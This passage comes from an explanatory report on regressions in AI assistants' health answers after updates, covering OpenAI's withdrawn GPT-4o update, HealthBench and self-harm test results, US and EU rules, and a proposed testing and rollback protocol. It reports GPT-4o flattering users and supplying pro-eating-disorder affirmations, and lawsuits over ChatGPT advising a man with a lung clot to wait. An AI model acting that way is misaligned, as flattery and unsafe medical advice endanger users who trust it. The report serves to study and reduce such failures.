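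They also tried a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. This is like using an older medical device for some patients, except that the cases are chosen by a signal rather than by a known characteristic, such as the scanner used.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught using a comparison of versions | Accuracy change with the comparison |
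|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40% | 27% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15% | 31% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0% | 29% | +1.8 points |

Choosing 10% of questions at random would catch about 10% of flips, and the signals usually did better. But the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one got right. The only clear net gain was three extra correct programs out of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. This is weak evidence that fallback would work in practice.

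The study is good evidence that ordinary updates to language models cause many negative flips, but the rates may not apply to current assistants. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the largest models, and they answered without the explicit reasoning phase that many assistants now use. Sheng and Lu also did not test them as medical assistants.

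### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented reversal of an assistant update took place in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It was the latest of five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

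*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. FDA's advice to test planned changes together as well as separately addresses this risk, but OpenAI did test the combined model, only not for sycophancy.

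Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the good results from users outweighed the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

The reversal was quick:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
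|---|---|
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases the update to users |
| April 26–27 | It monitors early use and feedback, and concludes that the model is misbehaving |
| Late April 27 | It changes the system instructions to reduce the harm |
| April 28 | It starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| May 2 | It publishes a detailed explanation |

The change to the instructions shows how quickly an assistant's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker looked for a cause by comparing the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, a comparison users normally can't make.

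OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, hallucination (making things up) and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It would add sycophancy tests, give expert testers' judgments more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

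These changes are sensible, and the first is the most important. A user's approval is a poor measure of a health answer, because someone who is wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may be pleased with the answer. A more direct test is to ask the model a question it answers correctly and then challenge the answer. In *AusClinBench*, most models kept their correct answers after a one-line challenge, but one abandoned its correct answer in 20% of cases.

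OpenAI caught the problem within days because the change in tone was noticeable in ordinary conversations. Users would be much less likely to notice if an update made answers about one drug less accurate. Someone who asks about that drug once has no earlier answer to compare the new one with, so a fast rollback gives little protection against such errors.

### Health results across versions of ChatGPT

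Most of the evidence shows health answers improving. In a review of 3,500 responses, OpenAI had physicians compare answers from successive models with answers written by other physicians. The reviewers rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users in mid-2026, above those from both the physicians and the older models. OpenAI also reported that the share of live health answers that automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months.

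An update can be urgent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a change to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to help people in distress. OpenAI reports that the score for acceptable answers in difficult conversations about mental health rose from 27% for the August version to 93%. The company chose these conversations because its models handled them badly, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer failures. Still, delaying the update for long to protect every earlier correct answer would have left many people with much worse support.

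Progress also depends on the test. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best score on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, was 94.7%, up from 60.2% in 2022. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, the best score was 81.6%, barely above the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached in 2023.

Two consecutive updates to OpenAI's models moved some health scores in opposite directions. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria.

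| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant → GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 → 55.0 | 57.0 → 53.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 → 31.4 | 33.1 → 30.1 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 → 95.5 | 95.5 → 96.2 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 → 54.0 | 60.5 → 60.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two columns, presumably because OpenAI tested different versions or let the model reason for longer. The September figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which links the two declines to much shorter answers. On HealthBench, the average answer was about 45% shorter, and OpenAI had not calibrated its length adjustment for answers that short.

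The decline may be partly harmless, because a shorter answer can be easier to understand and OpenAI considers HealthBench less informative than the Professional version for its best models. But the missing details could also include a warning that a particular patient needed. Unlike the average score, a count of which criteria the old version met and the new one missed would distinguish these possibilities. Test settings also affect scores. OpenAI corrected the health scores of a related model, GPT-6 Astra, 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly.

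The August update had a more serious setback in a test where simulated users try to draw the model into unsafe replies about self-harm over a long conversation. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Violations tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI calls the decline statistically significant. The first release of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored only 83.9%, so a comparison with that version alone would have shown an improvement. A medical change plan that compares each update only with the original device can miss a decline in the same way.

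OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in experiments with live users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy. As with GPT-4o, it gave more weight to reassuring results from live use than to a warning from another source. This time OpenAI published the warning, which is an improvement, but it did not report how many self-harm conversations the live experiments included. If there were few, the experiments could easily have missed a threefold increase in a rare kind of failure.

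### Results by age, language and condition

OpenAI's August report gives separate safety results for users under 18. On difficult conversations about eating disorders, the score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, though OpenAI found no statistically significant differences for this age group. The report does not break down health scores by language, dialect or medical condition.

An average score could hide a large loss in one language or specialty. The August update raised the HealthBench score by 3.6 points. If 5% of the conversations were in one language and their score fell by 20 points, a gain of about 4.8 points in the other conversations would still raise the average by 3.6. OpenAI works with physicians who together cover 49 languages and 26 specialties, so it could probably check at least the largest groups.

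OpenAI also has a good way to find the conversations for such a check. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took past conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and had the new model rewrite the final reply. This is close to running a medical device silently, and it lets a developer compare two versions on questions people have actually asked. OpenAI used it to estimate how often the new model produced disallowed content, and acknowledged that it could not fully recreate the original circumstances. To count the correct health answers lost in the update, physicians would have to grade both replies, starting with the conversations where the two versions gave different advice.

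## Which medical practices can be applied to general-purpose assistants

The FDA does not regulate most health chatbots, so it does not require their developers to retest health answers after an update. Developers could still use most of the practices that make device updates safer, but they would have to adapt them, because a general-purpose assistant has no single medical purpose and developers rarely learn what happened to the people it advised.

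### What US law covers now

Software that advises patients has no general exemption from device rules. The devices listed in FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support include a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. But the guidance set no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), so older policies still apply.

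Under its 2022 policy on device software, FDA oversees programs that give lay users a diagnosis or treatment recommendation specific to them. It does not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk programs that help people manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment. A separate policy covers wellness products, which Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* summarizes. Together, these policies suggest the following treatment of an assistant's answers:

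| What the software does | Probable US status |
|---|---|
| Encourages better sleep for general health | Not a device |
| Explains how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes | FDA does not enforce device rules if the risk is low |
| Asks about symptoms and recommends a type of health facility | On FDA's list of functions for which it does not enforce device rules |
| Tells a user which disease they probably have and how to treat it | A device that FDA intends to oversee |

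One conversation can move through all four rows in a few minutes.

An assistant's status as a medical device also depends on its intended use, and developers say their assistants are not for diagnosis. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Both let users connect their medical records. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that OpenAI's disclaimer does not by itself determine intended use, because FDA can infer it from a product's design and from how the company knows people use it. The argument is strongest where the assistant interprets a user's own records. For general questions it goes too far, because it would also cover search engines, which people use to diagnose themselves.

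The FDA's leaders have not resolved this. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then commissioner, said that companies whose software is "simply providing information" don't need FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*. In July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, disowned Makary's informal policy statements, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026), so a developer would be unwise to rely on Makary's remark.

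On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that writes text or creates images. It ranks risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not say which generative AI functions are devices in the first place. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, states that it is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. FDA received hundreds of comments, and still plans to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

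Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) is in some tension with the third row of the table. It reports that FDA treats telling a patient to seek emergency care as more directive, and so riskier, than giving a risk score, and that such advice can be dangerous by sending too few people or too many. The newer view is more convincing because an assistant accepts anything a user types, whereas an older symptom questionnaire asks fixed questions.

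A company can get FDA clearance for a product narrower than a general-purpose assistant. In June 2026 UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical device software with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). UpDoc's product performs certain care-related tasks that clinicians assign to it, so it has a defined purpose, which ChatGPT lacks.

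For now, courts may put more pressure on developers than the FDA does. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT told a Florida man with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, to "wait it out." CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. But a court judging one conversation might not consider whether an earlier version of ChatGPT would have answered better.

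### EU rules on modified general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new model has had to keep the model's technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties specifically requires developers to compare a model's health answers before and after an update.

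Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model is generally responsible for the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand medical conversations would use a tiny fraction of that, yet in the pneumothorax experiment, fine-tuning on 5,000 cases ruined a model's performance at its original hospital. The amount of computing is therefore a poor measure of how much an update changes health answers.

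A company that turns a general model into a diagnostic product that a notified body must assess will face the stricter duties for high-risk AI from August 2028. Under EU device law, a product's purpose depends mainly on what the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising, so a disclaimer probably protects a general assistant better in Europe than in the United States.

### Adapting the practices

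| Medical practice | Main obstacle | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded list of changes | One retraining affects every use | A list of health functions to retest after any change |
| Criteria fixed in advance | No single intended use | Separate criteria for each function |
| Sequestered set of correct cases | Few confirmed outcomes | Secret cases judged by doctors |
| Subgroup tests | Unknown patients | Age and language written into the cases |
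| Comparison with the original version | The original is long out of date | The best earlier result for each group |
| Version notices | Few users would read them | Alerts to people who received unsafe advice |
| Access to old versions | Old versions may be less safe | Fixed versions for companies that build devices |
| Rollback | Harm is hard to notice | Restoring the old version for one function |

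The maker of a medical device can promise in advance that it will change only certain things, because the device does one task. The developer of a general-purpose assistant may accidentally change the assistant's advice on chest pain while retraining it to write better programs. The developer can't list such effects in advance, but it can list the functions that matter most, such as advice on urgent symptoms or drug doses, and test them whenever it changes any part of the system.

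The developer of a general-purpose assistant also needs to test it on a schedule. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but generative AI can drift without a distinct change. For example, an assistant that searches the web may give different advice because a website changed.

Developers already have the tests they need to set criteria, but they don't always treat a bad result as binding. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse score on self-harm conversations. If OpenAI had fixed a margin of 3 points in advance, the model would have failed, and OpenAI would have had to repair it or justify an exception.

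**Test cases.** The lack of confirmed outcomes is a smaller problem for testing advice on when to seek care than for testing diagnoses. Someone with crushing chest pain should get emergency care even if the cause turns out to be heartburn, so doctors can judge the advice from what the person wrote. To judge a diagnosis, they would need to know what the person had.

A test set containing only cases that the old version got right in one attempt would exaggerate an update's losses, because some of those answers were right by chance. The set should therefore also include cases that the old version got wrong.

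Keeping the test cases secret is also difficult, because developers train language models on text from the internet and a tester has to send the cases to the developer's servers. An independent organization could hold the cases under an agreement that the developer won't store them or train on them. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a similar role for outside organizations.

**Patient groups.** An assistant can recognize the user's language but may not know their age, sex or medical history. A developer can get around this in testing by describing the same symptoms in a toddler, a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old. Some test cases should also be vague or badly worded, since the Petrie-Flom article warns that answers depend on how well users describe their symptoms and that disadvantaged users are more likely to trigger errors.

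**Earlier versions.** The developer should compare each new version with the best result that any released version achieved in each group, because comparing a 2026 assistant with its first release would set a very low bar. The developer can store the old answers, so it needs to rerun an old version only when it adds test cases.

Giving every user access to old versions is harder to defend, because people who preferred an older ChatGPT could have kept a version that handled mental health conversations much worse. Users also couldn't set up the fallback that Sheng and Lu tested, which sends risky questions to an old version. They note that their signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which closed models don't expose.

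The case for keeping old versions available is much stronger for companies that build medical devices on someone else's model. Under FDA's paper, the device maker would evaluate the finished product, as Covington explains, but the model's developer could change the model without the device maker noticing. FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help. A good contract would let the device maker keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

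Developers of general-purpose assistants can easily publish a version history, but most people asking about a rash won't read it. A better option is to alert affected users directly, using conversations the developer may still have. Makers of scan-reading software often can't do this. If a developer finds that a version gave dangerous doses of a drug for two weeks, it could alert the people who asked about that drug, unless they had deleted the conversation.

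A developer can roll back an update quickly, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, and doesn't have to do so for every question. If the developer can recognize questions about urgent symptoms, it can send only those to the old version.

### A protocol for advice on urgent symptoms

This hypothetical protocol is for one function, advising whether symptoms need emergency care today. It covers three languages and three age groups (children, adults under 65 and older adults), which makes nine groups. All the figures are illustrative.

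Each group has 400 emergencies and 300 cases that can safely wait, for a total of 6,300 cases across all groups. Three doctors judge each case from the description alone, and the main test uses only cases on which they agree. In some cases, a simulated patient mentions the crucial symptom only if the assistant asks. Native speakers write the cases in each language because translations may miss how people describe pain.

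**Repeated answers.** Each version answers every case ten times. A refusal to advise counts as a wrong answer. For each case, the developer calculates how much the share of correct answers changed. The variance of that measured change is

variance = *V* + 2*w* / *r*,

where *V* is the variance of the true changes between cases, *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) for a case with probability *p* of a correct answer, and *r* is the number of answers per version. For emergencies, suppose *V* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.04. One answer per version gives a variance of 0.09, and ten give 0.018. With a margin of 3 points and 400 emergencies, a harmless update would pass in one group about 52% of the time with single answers and over 99% of the time with ten.

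**Margins.** The update passes if the test rules out losses as large as these:

| | All groups together | Any one group |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in missed emergencies | 1 point | 3 points |
| Increase in needless alarms | 2 points | 5 points |

For cases that can wait, if *V* is 0.0225 and *w* is 0.08, a harmless update would pass every test about 88% of the time.

Because emergencies are rare, these margins would allow many more additional needless alarms than additional missed emergencies. Suppose a million people a week ask about symptoms and 2% have an emergency. A 1-point loss would mean 200 more missed emergencies a week, while a 2-point rise in needless alarms would send 19,600 more people to emergency rooms, if they followed the advice. Crowded emergency rooms can harm other patients, so it might be better to limit the rise in needless alarms to half a point. That would require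 about 12,000 cases that can wait instead of 2,700.

**Release rule.** Suppose an update produces these results:

| | Old version | New version | Change in points, with 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, all groups | 95.0% | 95.8% | +0.8 (+0.4 to +1.2) | Pass |
| Emergencies caught, children in the third language | 93.0% | 90.5% | −2.5 (−3.8 to −1.2) | Fail |
| Needless alarms, all groups | 15.0% | 16.0% | +1.0 (+0.3 to +1.7) | Pass |

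If the other groups pass, they get the update. Questions about children asked in the third language stay with the old version until a later update passes on new cases. If 400 of the 20,000 weekly emergencies come from this group, the split prevents 10 additional missed emergencies a week in the group, while the other groups gain about 240 correct warnings.

The developer also marks 100 obvious emergencies, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body. If the old version got one right all ten times and the new version gets it wrong at least two times out of ten, a doctor reviews the answers before release. Even if both versions are right 99% of the time, chance would trigger at least one review in about a third of updates. Those reviews are a small burden, but automatically blocking the updates would be excessive.

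The developer may change the assistant's instructions too often to run the full test each time. Testing on a tenth of the cases would almost certainly reveal a 3-point fall in emergencies caught across all groups, but might miss the same fall in a single group. The developer should therefore run the full test at least every few months and compare the results with the best earlier ones, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

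**Rollback trigger.** After the developer releases an update, the old version also answers a sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed and its answers hidden from users. Doctors review cases in which the two versions disagree about urgency until they find 20 emergencies that only one version caught. If the old version caught at least 15 of the 20, the developer restores it for this function and investigates. If the versions were equally good, a weekly check would trigger a false alarm about once a year.

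If the versions disagree on 2% of emergencies and 5% of other cases, doctors would have to read about 2,500 disagreements to find 20 that involve emergencies. The assistant as a whole would receive enough conversations for this within hours, but it would take about a year to receive enough in a language used in one conversation in 1,000.

Reports from users and clinicians could help when the affected group is small. At a 2024 meeting, FDA advisers suggested a central database of errors and periodic reviews of chat transcripts, according to RAPS's *Generative AI*. A single report of a missed emergency shouldn't trigger a rollback, but the developer should immediately test the old and new versions on similar cases.

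### The case against these controls

The most obvious objection is cost. With three doctors per case and five minutes per doctor, the 6,300 cases would take about 1,600 hours. OpenAI could afford this, since it used 262 doctors for HealthBench and would need about six hours from each. The work could be too expensive for a small developer, which is a good reason for an independent organization to maintain a shared set of cases.

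Delay is a more serious objection because most updates seem to improve health answers, and people who can't see a doctor may have no source of advice other than an assistant. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that lighter regulation is already benefiting consumers, though one of its examples, a wearable maker's partnership with Ferrari, is weak evidence of a health benefit.

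The protocol would cause much less delay than a regulator's review, since the developer can reuse most cases and collect the answers automatically. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, the developer could release it immediately and finish the test afterward, provided it publishes its reasons. Releasing an update to the groups for which it passes the test also avoids delaying it for everyone because of one group.

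Critics can also argue that developers will train models to do well on the test instead of in real conversations. The simplest trick would be to send almost everyone to the emergency room, which is why the protocol limits needless alarms as well as missed emergencies. Keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly makes subtler tricks harder, but no set of cases can cover everything people type. According to Digital Health Insights, FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable. A model's urgent-care advice could also improve while its advice on drug doses gets worse, so each important function needs its own test.

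Strict rules could lead developers to block health questions altogether. The Petrie-Flom article favors restrictions that stop people from seeking medical advice from ChatGPT Health. These would prevent some bad advice but could also prevent correct warnings to call an ambulance. Regulators should count those lost warnings as a harm, just as they should count correct answers lost after an update.
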